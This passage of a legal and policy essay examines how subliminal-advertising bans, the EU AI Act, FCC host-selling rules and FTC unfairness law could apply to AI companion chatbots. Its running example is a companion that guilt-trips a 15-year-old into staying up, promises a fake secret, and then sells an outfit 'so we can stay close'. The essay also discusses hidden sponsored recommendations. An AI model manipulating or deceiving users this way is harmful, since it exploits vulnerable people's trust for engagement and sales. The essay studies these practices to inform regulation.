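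People are also poor judges of whether a hidden message has affected them. Greenwald and colleagues (1991) gave volunteers self-help tapes with supposed subliminal messages to improve memory or self-esteem, and secretly switched half of the labels. The tapes did not have the effects their makers claimed, but many volunteers believed they had improved in whatever the label promised. A regulator who relies on complaints about hidden influence could easily pursue harmless messages and miss effective ones.

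Banning a rare and weak technique is still reasonable. It reassures the public and discourages companies from trying to develop a stronger version. Advertisers lose little because, as Silverglate observes, other kinds of advertising quickly replace the forbidden kind. The ban is useful mostly because it settles a principle before anyone has money at stake.

Unlike subliminal advertising, the pleas and teasers that AI companions use are common on several popular apps and do keep people talking, at least within a single session. Operators that profit from the extra time would have a reason to fight a ban in court and look for loopholes. The subliminal advertising rules caused little conflict, so they don't help predict how a ban on these techniques would fare.

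### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The closest successor to these rules is Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2, 2025. It covers subliminal techniques and much more. It bans companies from selling, supplying or using an AI system that meets four conditions. The goodnight example shows how hard these conditions are to meet. In it, a companion tells a 15-year-old leaving for the night that it will be lonely and has something to reveal.

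The Act's ban applies only if the system uses "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness or purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The second half of that phrase means the technique need not be hidden. The Act's preamble includes techniques that people notice but are "not able to control or resist", which fairly describes what a regulator fears from a companion's plea.

Operators could have used the word "purposefully" to escape the ban whenever nobody had ordered the plea. The European Commission interpreted the word more broadly in its February 2025 guidelines. It included techniques that objectively aim to undermine a person's free choice, and it recognised that a system can learn manipulation from its training data or from human feedback. A plea that emerged because training rewarded long sessions could therefore qualify. But the guidelines do not bind the courts,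 and an operator could argue that this interpretation is too broad.

Either the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour is enough. This helps a regulator who has usage records but no memo showing intent. If teenagers who receive the plea to stay remain for 20 minutes, and similar teenagers who receive a polite goodnight leave at once, the operator's own data would be good evidence of distortion.

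Under the EU AI Act, the distortion of a person's behavior must come from "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision" and must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The Act adapts this test from EU consumer law, where the decision has to concern a transaction, but under the Act any decision can count, including a decision to stay awake.

An operator's best argument about the technique is that it isn't hidden, since the teenager knows what time it is, knows that the companion is software and can read every word. But the plea suggests that someone will suffer if the teenager leaves, and the promise of a revelation leaves out the one fact the teenager needs to judge whether it is worth waiting for. The case for calling the technique hidden is strongest if the companion has nothing to reveal, because the message is then false.

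The decision must cause **significant harm**, or be reasonably likely to, whether to the user or to someone else. The Commission considers factors such as how severe and lasting the harm is and how vulnerable the affected people are. One late night would not meet this standard, but months of lost sleep or a growing dependence might, because the preamble allows for harm that builds up over time. The experiments on farewells did not measure lost sleep or dependence.

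The Commission's examples show how much the ban depends on this last condition. The ban is meant to cover products like the companion app in one example, which imitates human emotion, makes users attached, encourages addiction-like behaviour and could contribute to suicide. In another example, a therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission considers it unlikely to cause significant harm and so outside the ban. The FCC's notice would condemn the same techniques on the air regardless of the result.

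Article 5(1)(b) suits the 15-year-old's case better. It forbids AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. A regulator who uses it does not have to prove a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique, but must still show that exploiting the teenager's age distorts behaviour and carries the same risk of significant harm. This makes the case easier to bring than one under Article 5(1)(a), but the same evidence is missing.

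The penalties are far heavier than any in the history of subliminal advertising. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, and many companion developers are small. Linky's developers took in an estimated $700,000 in one month. If they earned that every month and had no other revenue, 7% of a year's turnover would be about $590,000.

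National authorities have been able to impose these fines since August 2, 2025, though many member states were late in choosing an authority. By the end of that year, no authority had announced a fine under Article 5(1)(a). Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025, but under privacy law.

### A message the user can read

A statute that copied the FCC's words would allow the goodnight message, because the teenager reads that the companion will be lonely and no part of the message is below the threshold of awareness. It would allow the next day's offer to sell an outfit "so we can stay close" for the same reason. The alcohol regulation would also allow both messages if a legislature extended it to companions.

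A supporter of the ban could reply that something is still hidden, because the teenager sees the words but does not know why they are there. They may have appeared because similar words kept thousands of other users awake. A teenager who knew that might discount the plea, much as viewers discount a commercial once they recognise it as one. The British phrase "fully aware" gives this reading some support, because a court could plausibly hold that a person who misunderstands a message's purpose is not fully aware of what has occurred.

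But almost all persuasion would fail that test. People rarely know why an advertiser chose a particular song or why a shop assistant was friendly. Silverglate makes a similar objection to broad bans on subliminal communication, since gestures, posture and tone of voice can all change what a speaker conveys without the listener noticing. A legislator who defined the offence as an undisclosed purpose would have to explain why it covers a companion's sadness but not a sentimental insurance commercial.

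American broadcasting law already deals with hidden purposes through a different rule, which requires disclosure. Stations must identify the sponsor of paid material because "members of the public should know who is trying to persuade them", according to the FCC's 2008 manual. An operator that followed this model could disclose that its companion's messages are designed to encourage longer conversations and still send messages pleading with users to stay.

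A disclosure like that would probably achieve little, like the AI labels that Cheng and colleagues tested. Many participants in the farewell experiment evidently noticed that the chatbot was delaying them but answered it anyway. Ignorance is at most part of the problem, and a ban based on it would not protect users who understand what the companion is doing and still find it hard to leave.

Legislators can still follow the FCC in prohibiting an attempt "whether effective or not". A statute could forbid conduct that an inspector can see in a transcript, such as an emotional appeal in reply to a goodbye, without requiring proof that it worked on a particular teenager. This would avoid the hardest parts of Article 5. The statute would need much more care than the subliminal rules did, because many users want their companion to say that it missed them, whereas viewers never asked for hidden slogans.

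## Separating trusted characters from sales, as host-selling rules do

Host-selling means using a children's programme's own character or presenter to sell products in or next to that programme. The FCC has restricted it on American television since 1974. Unlike the subliminal rules, this restriction covers messages that children can clearly see and hear but that come from a character they trust. An AI companion that sells its user an outfit is doing something very similar.

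### Why the FCC worried about familiar characters

The FCC took up children's television in 1971 and published its policy in 1974. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described the findings behind the policy in a later case, *Action for Children's Television v. F.C.C.* (1987). The FCC had found that children trust sales pitches much more than adults do and are easier to sway, and that "very young children cannot distinguish conceptually between programming and advertising".

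Failing to recognise an advertisement and trusting the character in it are separate weaknesses. A four-year-old who cannot tell where the cartoon stops may not realise that anyone is selling anything. An older child may recognise the commercial and still want the cereal because a favourite character recommends it. The FCC based its host-selling policy mainly on trust. Its *Children's Television Obligations Of Digital Television Broadcasters* (2006) repeats the argument that advertisers can take unfair advantage of the relationship between young children and the characters they trust.

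Dale Kunkel tested both ideas in *Children and Host-Selling Television Commercials* (1988). He showed children aged four to five and seven to eight commercials featuring cartoon characters, alongside either those characters' own programme or a different one. Both age groups were worse at telling the commercial from the programme when the programme featured the same characters. The older children also responded more favourably to the commercial in that setting.

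The older children's response is more relevant to companions, since a 15-year-old can recognize a sales offer. But Kunkel's participants were much younger and had only watched these characters. A companion replies to users and remembers what they say, which could make its recommendations more persuasive, though we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

### The rules, from 1974 to the web

The 1974 policy required stations to keep programmes and commercials clearly apart. Stations do this with a "bumper", a short announcement that the programme is about to pause.

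A bumper between a cartoon and a commercial does little good if the cartoon's hero then appears in the commercial selling cereal. The host-selling policy therefore bars characters and presenters from selling in commercials during or next to a programme in which they appear. The same commercial can run beside another programme, so the character can still advertise cereal, but not to viewers who have just been watching the character's own programme.

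The FCC also wanted less advertising in children's programmes, and in 1974 it used the broadcasters' voluntary limits as its benchmark. In 1990 Congress set the present limits of 10.5 minutes of commercial matter an hour at weekends and 12 on weekdays.

The last rule concerns program-length commercials. If a station advertises a product during a children's programme associated with that product, the FCC counts the entire programme as advertising. A half-hour cartoon then uses up nearly three hours' worth of the weekend advertising allowance, so a single such commercial breaks the limit.

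These rules nearly disappeared in the 1980s. In August 1984 the FCC abolished its limits on television advertising, on the theory that viewers would stop watching stations that showed too much of it. The decision did not mention children. The agency did not confirm until 1986 that it had abolished the children's limits too, and it gave its reasons in two sentences and parts of two footnotes. In June 1987 the D.C. Circuit found this explanation inadequate and told the FCC to provide a better one.

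Toy companies were meanwhile making cartoons about their own toys. One of the best known was *He-Man and the Masters of the Universe*, about a line of Mattel action figures. According to the D.C. Circuit's *National Association for Better Broadcasting v. Federal Communications Commission* (1987), Mattel and its production partner spent an estimated $14 million on the first 65 episodes, then gave them to stations in return for two minutes of advertising time per episode. The Los Angeles station KCOP agreed not to run commercials for He-Man products during the programme or next to it, but the programme itself could still show the toys without breaking that agreement.

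In 1985 the FCC dismissed complaints from Action for Children's Television, a campaign group, about He-Man and seven other programmes with product tie-ins. The FCC would treat a programme as a commercial only if the programme and advertising were so interwoven that together they amounted to a single promotion, and it accepted the stations' good-faith view that these cartoons were real entertainment.

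Another group, the National Association for Better Broadcasting, appealed on a narrower point and won. It argued that KCOP should have announced who was paying for He-Man, since Mattel's name appeared only in the closing credits, at what the group called "near subliminal speed". The court held that the duty to identify sponsors applies even when a programme is not wholly commercial, and sent the case back to the FCC.

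Congress restored limits on advertising time in the Children's Television Act of 1990 and told the FCC to consider each station's compliance when renewing its licence. In 1991 the FCC settled on its present test for a program-length commercial, under which a cartoon about a toy is legal unless the station also advertises the toy during it. He-Man would pass this test as KCOP had agreed to show it. The FCC gave up on the larger problem of toy-based cartoons, but anyone can apply its test by watching the broadcast, without having to decide whether the cartoon is essentially an advertisement.

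By 2004 many characters had websites with shops. The FCC's *Children's Television Obligations Of Digital Television Broadcasters* (2004) responded by restricting the web addresses that stations could display in programmes for children aged 12 and under. A station could show an address during the programme only if the site met four conditions:

- It had to offer a substantial amount of non-commercial content.
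- Its main purpose could not be commercial.
- It had to label its commercial sections clearly.
- The page at that address could not be used for selling.

A separate host-selling restriction barred stations from showing a website's address, even in a commercial, if the site used the programme's characters to sell.

Broadcasters objected that characters often just decorate a page or guide children around it, and that the wording seemed to forbid selling a character's merchandise anywhere on the site. A group that included Disney, Viacom and the American Academy of Pediatrics negotiated a narrower version, which the FCC adopted in 2006.

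The narrower rule applies to web pages mainly devoted to free content about the programme or one of its characters. If those pages sell products featuring a character from the programme, or use the character to actively sell products, the station may not display their address during or next to the programme. A separate shop elsewhere on the site may sell the same products. Third-party sites are exempt, and so are pages that mix characters from several programmes. The FCC had separated characters from sales on television mostly by time, but this rule separates them by page, which suits an app better than separation by time.

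### The enforcement record

The FCC's *Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation* (2022) describes two earlier cases that show how small a violation can be. In 2008 the agency brought a case against the television station WBNX over a Game Boy commercial that ran during *Pokémon*, in which half of the letter "M" and the letters "ON" from the word "Pokémon" were visible for slightly more than one second. The FCC counted the whole programme as a commercial. In a 2010 case it did the same to an episode of *Yu-Gi-Oh!* because of a brief reference to the show's trading cards.

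The FCC rarely excused violations that stations said were accidental. The owner of a Baltimore station blamed human error and its suppliers, and said that two of the offending commercials had arrived in live feeds from the Fox network. The FCC rejected these excuses in *Chesapeake Television Licensee, Inc* (2000) and upheld a $10,000 fine for five violations, four of them program-length commercials. According to the same order, the agency routinely fined stations more for program-length commercials than for a larger number of ordinary overruns.

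The FCC learns of many violations from the stations. Each station files an annual certificate on its advertising limits and, when it applies to renew its licence, must declare whether it complied throughout the previous term. Stations have a strong reason to answer carefully, because they need the renewal to stay on the air.

The largest case began with such admissions. Between November 10 and December 16, 2018, stations across the country showed a commercial for the Hot Wheels Super Ultimate Garage toy 11 times during eight half-hour episodes of *Team Hot Wheels*. Sinclair Broadcast Group, one of the largest owners of American stations, had supplied both the programme and the commercial. It withdrew the commercial when it discovered the mistake. At least one station reported the error in its public file in January 2019, but the FCC did not propose a fine until late 2020, after stations had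 started to mention the error in their renewal applications.

| Date | Step in the Hot Wheels case | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| November 2020 | FCC proposes a fine for one Baltimore station | $20,000, which the station paid |
| September 2022 | FCC proposes fines for 21 licensees | $3,374,000, including $2,652,000 for Sinclair |
| September 2024 | FCC orders 19 station groups to pay | $3,334,000 |
| June 2025 | Sinclair settles this case along with other matters | $500,000 |

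The 2022 total comes from TV Technology's *FCC Fines Broadcasters More than $3.3M for KidVid Violations* and the 2024 total from the FCC's *In the Matter of Cunningham Broadcasting Corporation, et al* (2024). Most Sinclair stations faced fines of $32,000 each, while stations with smaller owners faced $20,000. Sinclair's size counted against it, as did its record of 11 FCC fines or admonishments for program-length commercials over the previous 17 years. A company with so many stations is likely to repeat some violations, but the earlier penalties had evidently not persuaded Sinclair to check its children's programmes properly, since no employee noticed for more than a month that Hot Wheels commercials were running during a Hot Wheels programme.

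The FCC's commissioners approved the 2024 order by three votes to two. Wiley Rein's *Children's Programming Commercial Limits Violations Result in $3M Fine for Broadcasters* (2024) explains that the dissenters questioned whether the FCC could still impose fines after recent Supreme Court decisions. One of them, Brendan Carr, also criticized how the agency had calculated the amount. But he conceded that "nobody disputes that a violation took place", according to TV Technology's *FCC Orders $3.3M in Fines Against 113 TV Stations*.

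Carr was chairman by the time Sinclair settled for less than a fifth of its original fine. The settlement, in the FCC's *Sinclair Broadcast Group, LLC, Applications for Renewal of License and Pending Matters* (2025), also resolved complaints about late paperwork and faulty captions. Sinclair promised to set up a compliance plan, and the FCC renewed its licences. TV Technology's *FCC Settles Kidvid Cases With More Broadcasters* reports that Sinclair did not admit wrongdoing, and that the FCC settled with several other station owners the next month. But the agency still enforced its children's television rules. That July, TelevisaUnivision agreed to pay $300,000 over separate violations, according to HispanicAd's *Twin 'KidVid' Violations Resolved As TelevisaUnivision Inks Consent Decree* (2025).

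The case took more than six years, but the FCC spent almost none of that time deciding whether anyone had broken the rule. It did not have to show that a child had mistaken the commercial for the programme, asked for the garage or suffered harm. Nor did it need evidence of intent to break the rule, because "willful" in the law it enforces means only that the station meant to broadcast what it broadcast. Stations could not shift the blame to Sinclair, even where they had no technical means of changing the commercials in its programming, because the licence holder is always responsible.

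A law on companions could adopt that last principle. An operator that runs its companion on another company's language model is much like a station that takes a network's feed. The operator may not control every sentence, but it chose the supplier and earns money from the result. If the operator is liable for whatever the companion offers for sale, it has a reason to test the model before release and to filter its replies afterwards.

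### Why the rule never reached YouTube

Wiley Rein's article begins with a chocolate bar that one author's children love. They know about it because the YouTuber who sells it promotes it in his videos. According to the article, this kind of host-selling would lead to a fine on broadcast television.

The Children's Television Act covers broadcasters and cable operators, but not YouTube. When broadcasters claimed in the dispute over web addresses that the FCC was regulating the internet, it replied that its rule covered only the advertising of websites on television. A television presenter could therefore move to YouTube and sell chocolate to the same children in the middle of a video.

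Congress tied the protection to one way of delivering programmes, and children then switched to another. A statute on companions could become outdated just as fast if it covers only standalone apps, since the same character could appear in a game or a toy. California's definition of a companion chatbot already excludes certain video game characters. A safer definition would depend on what the software does, such as maintaining a relationship with a user while offering them things to buy.

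### Advertising inside chatbots

In late 2026, some prominent chatbot advertising is still visibly separate from the conversation. ChatGPT's labelled advertisements and HiWaifu's full-screen videos both resemble a commercial break, and a rule could require this separation without much trouble. At present, the separation in ChatGPT is a product decision that OpenAI could reverse.

A visible border between chats and advertisements also separates them less than the border between programs and commercials did on television. A cereal company in 1974 didn't know what a child had said to a cartoon character. OpenAI matches advertisements to current and past chats, so what a person confides to the chatbot can determine which advertisements appear, and the chatbot can help sell a product without mentioning it.

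When a chatbot recommends a sponsor's product in its own reply, there is no separation between the character and the advertisement. Tang, Sun and colleagues tested this in *GenAI Advertising* (2024) by building a chatbot that worked personalised product advertisements into its answers. They had 179 people use a version with no advertisements, unlabelled advertisements or labelled ones. Participants struggled to notice the advertisements and rated responses with unlabelled ones more highly. Once they learned what the chatbot was doing, they found it manipulative and intrusive, and trusted it less.

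An operator that followed its users' ratings would therefore choose to hide the advertisements. The study used a general assistant that participants had no history with, so its results don't show how people would respond to a companion they have known for a year. They might be quicker to notice when it suddenly praises a brand of headphones, or less inclined to suspect it.

*Companion chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill that would ban product placement in companions' chats with children, warns that advertisements in a conversation are likely to feel like a friend's recommendation. The committee asks readers to "imagine learning your best friend got paid to suggest a certain restaurant". It cites no experiment, but the comparison fits what Tang and colleagues found. People accept a friend's suggestion because they think it reflects what the friend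 expects them to enjoy, and they feel betrayed when they learn the friend was paid.

The comparison works less well once the payment is disclosed. People knowingly buy from friends who earn a commission, for example at home sales parties, partly because it is awkward to refuse a friend. A "sponsored" label tells the buyer about the commission but doesn't make refusing less awkward. The polite replies in the farewell experiments suggest that such social pressure affects even people who know they are talking to software. For a companion that sells, the television rule goes further than a label because it keeps the character from doing the selling.

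### The paid outfit

If a conversation counts as a programme, the companion's offer to sell the 15-year-old an outfit is clearly host-selling. A regulator would need only the transcript, which shows the character offering something for money. The regulator would not have to prove that the teenager felt pressured or link the offer to the previous night's plea.

However, the teenager is three years too old for the television rules. A legislator covering 15-year-olds cannot rely on the finding that very young children don't recognise advertising, because a 15-year-old knows that the outfit costs money. The case for covering them has to rest on trust, and Kunkel's result for seven- and eight-year-olds supports that only indirectly. The same argument would apply to many adults who love their companions, so an age limit at 18 would need a further justification, such as teenagers' weaker self-control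 or their parents' right to supervise spending.

Timing is a harder problem because a companion has no schedule. When a television programme ends, its characters may then sell cereal beside a different programme. A conversation with a companion resumes every evening, and the software retains the last one. In the example, the offer comes a day after the plea, but it still comes from the same character in the same relationship, so a longer wait would not help. The operator can't give the sale to an unfamiliar character either, because the outfit is for this companion, which is the programme, the presenter and part of what the teenager is paying for.

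Treating the whole app as a program-length commercial would achieve nothing, because the law does not limit advertising minutes in apps. It does on television, where a half-hour commercial exceeds the limit. The label would also fit far too many products, including all five apps that Rauh and colleagues audited, since each sells a virtual currency.

The 2006 website rule offers a better model. The operator could keep a shop on a separate screen, with ordinary descriptions and prices, and let users go there when they choose. The companion would never mention the shop, link to it or comment on anything in it. If the teenager asked about a new outfit, the app could answer with a plain notice in the operator's name. Replika would have to take the companion's avatar off its subscription screens and stop it from reacting to purchases.

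Operators could fairly object that this makes the product worse. Some users enjoy dressing a character and hearing it comment on the result. Purchases also help pay for the free version, much as the FCC argued in 1986 that advertising pays for children's programmes. But the rule would still let users buy from the shop, and the operator would lose only the sales that depend on the companion's encouragement. If those sales are a large share of its revenue, the case for the rule is stronger, because the operator is relying heavily on that encouragement to sell.

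An operator could get around a rule separating its companion from sales, much as Mattel got around the FCC's host-selling rule with He-Man. KCOP ran no He-Man commercials beside the programme, but the programme still created demand. A companion could likewise say "I'm tired of this coat", without naming a product or price, and leave the teenager to find the shop. Banning every remark about clothes would be absurd, so legislators have to accept a rule that misses some hints. They could ban any reference to something the operator sells, which software can check against the shop's catalogue. This would rule out "the blue coat in the shop would suit me", but an operator could still legally train its companion to drop hints like the first remark.

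The rule does not apply to the first night's plea, because the companion sells nothing in it. An ad-supported app does profit when the teenager stays, but if that made the plea a sales pitch, every friendly word from the companion would be one too. The operator could therefore comply fully and still have the companion beg the teenager to stay up, as long as the companion did not mention the shop while doing so.

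## Bringing individual cases under unfairness and deception law

A rule that bars AI companions from selling to users would need new legislation, and it would still let them plead with a teenager to keep chatting at bedtime. Section 5 of the FTC Act is already in force and could apply to both practices. The FTC was using it against companies that took advantage of children long before chatbots existed. But nearly all of the cases relevant to companions ended in settlements, so courts have rarely ruled on the arguments a regulator would want to reuse.

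### What the FTC has to prove

In a letter to a congressional committee, the FTC (1983) set out three elements of deception:

- A company makes a representation, leaves something out or does something else that is likely to mislead. The FTC does not have to find anyone who was actually misled.
- The people likely to be misled are acting reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people choose or do about a product.

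If a company aims a claim at a particular audience, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would interpret it. The FTC has explained that an interpretation that would be unreasonable for an adult may be reasonable for a child. But a claim is not deceptive just because a few people misunderstand it. In an example the FTC borrowed from an older case, a baker who sells Danish pastry in America is not engaging in deception, even though a few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

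The FTC also treats materiality and injury as "different names for the same concept". If a false claim probably changed people's choices, the FTC presumes it probably hurt them. A regulator with good evidence that a practice changes behaviour but little evidence that it harms anyone should therefore consider a deception case first.

Unfairness has no such presumption. The FTC defined it in a letter to two senators in December 1980, when Congress was still angry about the agency's 1978 proposal to restrict children's advertising. Congress wrote the definition into the FTC Act in 1994. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. The FTC may treat public policy as evidence but not as the main basis for its decision. The FTC therefore has to show more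 than that exploiting a lonely teenager is wrong.

Under the 1980 letter, most injuries that count involve money, but unwarranted risks to health or safety also qualify, and a small harm to many people can be substantial. Emotional harm ordinarily does not make a practice unfair. A footnote allows for a possible exception in an extreme case with clear tangible injury, citing the federal law that bars debt collectors from making harassing late-night phone calls.

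### The children's cases

The FTC alleged unfairness in all of the following cases.

| Date | Company | Practice | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | Hudson Pharmaceutical | Used Spider-Man to advertise vitamins to children | Settled. Hudson had to stop advertising the vitamins to children |
| 1991–92 | Audio Communications, Teleline and Phone Programs | Advertised telephone numbers with a charge for each call to children | All three settled |
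| 1997–99 | R.J. Reynolds | Advertised Camel cigarettes with the cartoon character Joe Camel | The FTC dismissed its own complaint |
| 2014 | Apple | Let children buy items in apps without a parent's consent to the charges | Settled for at least $32.5 million in refunds |
| 2014 | Google | Did the same in its Android app store | Settled for at least $19 million in refunds |
| 2014–17 | Amazon | Did the same in its app store | The FTC won in court. More than $70 million in charges became eligible for refunds |
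| 2022 | Epic Games | Charged *Fortnite* players for unwanted purchases and connected children and teenagers with strangers by default | Settled for $245 million in refunds and a $275 million children's privacy penalty |

The Hudson case looks most like a companion case because a character children trusted did the persuading. The FTC alleged that children cannot judge whether they need vitamins and that Spider-Man's endorsement might lead them to take too many, which can be dangerous. It alleged a risk of physical harm and did not need to show that a child had been poisoned. Two years earlier, it had settled a similar case with General Foods, whose cereal commercials showed the naturalist Euell Gibbons eating wild plants that children might try to copy. But both companies settled before the 1980 letter, when the FTC used a looser standard of unfairness.

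The injury in the telephone cases was financial. Children dialled the numbers and the charges went to their parents, who had no reasonable way to control the spending beforehand. Congress passed a law on these services in 1992, and the FTC's resulting rule forbids advertising them to children under 12 unless they are genuinely educational. To enforce it, an official only has to identify the service and the audience.

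The Joe Camel case is an appealing precedent for claims that a likeable character draws children into a harmful habit. The FTC closed an investigation of the campaign in 1994 because a majority of commissioners did not think the evidence showed that it led children to smoke. In 1997 the FTC filed a complaint after all, alleging among other things that Camel's market share had become larger among children than among adults. R.J. Reynolds retired the character within weeks. A 1998 settlement between the tobacco companies and the states banned cartoons from cigarette advertising, and the FTC dropped its case in January 1999 because it had no further relief to gain.

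No judge decided whether the Joe Camel advertising campaign was unfair. The FTC struggled to link the campaign to smoking, even though smoking was already known to be deadly. A regulator bringing an equivalent case over an AI companion would have to prove both that the companion's messages cause heavy use and that heavy use is harmful.

The cases over in-app purchases were much easier. After a parent entered a password on an Apple device, a child could keep buying for 15 minutes without further approval, and Apple did not explain this to parents. Single charges could reach $99.99. One parent reported that a daughter had spent $2,600 in a game called *Tap Pet Hotel*, and Apple had received at least tens of thousands of complaints. Google allowed purchases for 30 minutes, and its employees called the problem "friendly fraud".

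Joshua Wright, an FTC commissioner and economist, dissented from the Apple settlement. He argued that only a tiny share of customers had been harmed, while the rest benefited from not having to re-enter a password for each purchase, and that the FTC had not properly weighed the harm against the benefit. Operators accused of unfairness will probably make a similar argument.

Amazon refused to settle on the FTC's terms, and in 2016 a federal judge in Seattle applied all three parts of the unfairness test. The judge found that the unauthorised charges and the time parents spent seeking refunds were both substantial injuries. The judge rejected Amazon's argument that parents could have avoided the charges by using its parental controls, because parents could not be expected to know that an app labelled "free" would let a child spend money. Convenience did not justify the charges, because Amazon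 could have kept purchases simple and still asked the account holder for consent.

A regulator could follow this decision closely in a case about a child's purchases from a companion, but it would be harder to obtain refunds. In 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the provision the FTC had used to get refunds from Amazon does not authorise them. According to the *Testimony of the Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the agency had relied on that provision for most refunds in fraud cases for 40 years, and it is asking Congress to restore the power.

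The Epic case involved both financial and non-financial injuries. *Fortnite*'s confusing buttons led players to buy things with a single press, sometimes while the game was loading, and for a time children could buy the game's currency without a parent's consent. Epic also had voice and text chat on by default and matched children and teenagers with strangers, some of whom bullied, threatened or harassed them. The FTC called these defaults unfair, and the settlement required Epic to leave chat off for children and teenagers unless they or their parents turned it on.

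The chat allegation is the best precedent for calling a product's design unfair because of what happens in a conversation. The current FTC has also alleged harm without financial loss. It told Congress that in 2025 it accused Pornhub's operators of unfairly exposing users to child sexual abuse material and videos made without consent. But these allegations also ended in settlements, and they concerned threats and abuse, which are far more obviously harmful than a chatbot saying it will be lonely.

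Some recent cases have also covered teenagers, who are too old for the federal children's privacy law. In January 2025 the developer of the game *Genshin Impact* agreed to pay $20 million and stop selling random prize draws to players under 16 without a parent's consent. A companion app like Linky, which sells random draws of collectible cards, could face a similar case.

### The goodnight message as deception

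The messages in the goodnight example contain three claims that the FTC could challenge as false: that the companion will be lonely, that it has something to reveal, and that buying the outfit will keep the companion and the teenager close. Some of these claims would be much easier to disprove than others.

A companion's claim to be lonely is the hardest to challenge. FTC attorney Michael Atleson wrote in *Succor Borne Every Minute*, a 2024 guidance post for businesses, that these products do not have feelings. An operator would reply that teenage users know this and enjoy the fiction, just as a cinema audience knows that the actor isn't really crying. The FTC generally ignores exaggeration that ordinary people do not take seriously. It could answer the operator with a survey of what teenage users believe. A small "AI" label would not necessarily protect the operator, because the FTC does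 not accept that a routine disclaimer always cures a misleading message.

The promise to reveal a secret is easier to check. If the companion had nothing to reveal, the promise was false even within the fiction. The FTC is suing over a similar trick, in a case that was still in court in April 2026. The agency alleges that the company behind Sendit, an anonymous messaging app popular with teenagers, sent users fake messages and then sold them a membership that would supposedly reveal the sender. However, a language model can invent a secret as soon as the teenager asks for it, so a companion's operator, unlike Sendit's, could say that the companion kept its promise.

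A regulator can test the claim about staying close by comparing how the companion treats users who buy the outfit with how it treats those who don't. If it treats both groups the same, the purchase does nothing for the relationship and the claim is misleading. If it becomes warmer to users who pay, the claim is true and the deception case fails, although many people would find that more disturbing. The regulator would then have to argue that selling affection to a teenager is unfair.

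The companion's omissions may also be deceptive. The FTC has found deception where a salesperson misrepresented the purpose of the first contact with a customer. That comparison is close if the operator planned the plea to prepare teenagers for the next day's sale, but weaker if training produced the plea and a separate system chose the outfit. The FTC judges the whole course of dealing rather than each message separately, so it can at least consider the two nights together. A proposed FTC policy statement of July 2026 would go further and treat some undisclosed aims in AI design as deceptive.

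**Who counts as a reasonable consumer** depends on the operator's audience. If the app targets teenagers or mainly affects them, the FTC can ask how a reasonable 15-year-old would understand the messages. If nearly all users are adults, the operator will insist on an adult's point of view. Which view applies may depend on the operator's own data on users' ages. The FTC could also define the group as people who have become attached to a companion. In its 1983 letter, the FTC accepted that terminally ill people may be especially susceptible to claims of a cure, and attached users may be just as ready to believe that the companion needs something. No court appears to have ruled on that argument.

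The deception case is strongest on materiality. The FTC presumes that express claims and claims about a product's central characteristics are material. Christopher Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection bureau, suggested in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium* (2026) that promises about privacy may matter less to buyers because privacy is often a secondary characteristic. Affection can hardly be secondary in an AI companion, because people use the product for company.

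Although the goodnight plea sells nothing, a false claim only has to affect "conduct regarding a product", which includes staying in the app. The farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues provide evidence of this effect, and people stayed longest after the teaser. The experiments did not measure harm, but a deception case may not require proof of it.

The ChangeLab Solutions fact sheet on misleading advertisements describes an early warning in which FTC staff objected that KidsCom, a children's website, had presented product information as an independent appraisal when it was not. A companion that praises a sponsor's headphones as a personal favourite would do much the same. Atleson advises companies to make clear which parts of a chatbot's output are paid.

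An operator can avoid many deception cases by changing what its companion says. "Please stay a bit longer" contains no false statement, but it may be just as effective as a false one at keeping a teenager in the conversation if the companion has learned when the teenager is lonely.

### The same messages as unfairness

Unfairness does not require a false statement, so it could also cover the honest version of the plea. The FTC would have a strong case over the outfit if the app, without asking the teenager's mother, charged a card she had stored on the phone. She would have lost money, she could not have avoided a charge she did not know about, and the app could easily have asked for her consent. The Amazon case was the same, except that it did not involve a companion. The companion's appeal to closeness would make the facts look worse, but the FTC wouldn't need it to prove unfairness.

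One outfit may cost only a few dollars, so the FTC would count all the children who bought something, add up the charges, and collect complaints and refund requests, as it did with Apple. These are ordinary business records, and the FTC would not need a psychologist to interpret them.

The case is weaker if the facts change. App stores now offer parents ways to approve a child's purchases, partly because of the cases against them. If the mother approved the outfit, she consented. If the teenager spent a birthday gift card, no adult was charged without authorisation, and the teenager knew the price and paid it. The FTC would then have to argue that attachment to the companion made the choice not fully free, a question none of the in-app purchase cases decided.

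This claim is harder to make because the teenager has lost only time and perhaps some sleep. The judge in the Amazon case counted time as an injury, but that time was spent recovering money. Nobody has yet shown that time spent in an unwanted conversation also counts. The teaser added 82 seconds in the experiment, so if a million people received one and reacted similarly, they would lose about 23,000 hours in total. The FTC might call that a small harm to many people, but a court could just as well call it a million trivial harms, which the 1980 letter excludes.

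Attachment is no easier to use. Users in the trial by Kirk and colleagues felt sad when conversations ended, but that is emotional harm, which ordinarily does not count as injury. Some users would also say that their attachment is the best thing about the app. The footnote's example of debt collectors helps a regulator a little, since late-night calls can disturb sleep and frighten people, but the footnote also requires clear tangible injury.

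Health is a better argument, because losing an hour's sleep on most school nights could damage a teenager's health. The law covers practices that are "likely to cause" injury, so the FTC would not have to wait for a diagnosis. It could use the operator's logs to measure how often companions plead with users under 18 after midnight and how long those users then stay. An internal experiment that randomly removed the plea would be better evidence, because it would show how much of the late-night use the plea caused. The FTC would then need medical evidence on the effects of losing that much sleep. The injury is much clearer when a companion encourages self-harm, but that case would be about dangerous content and would do little to establish that pleading is unfair.

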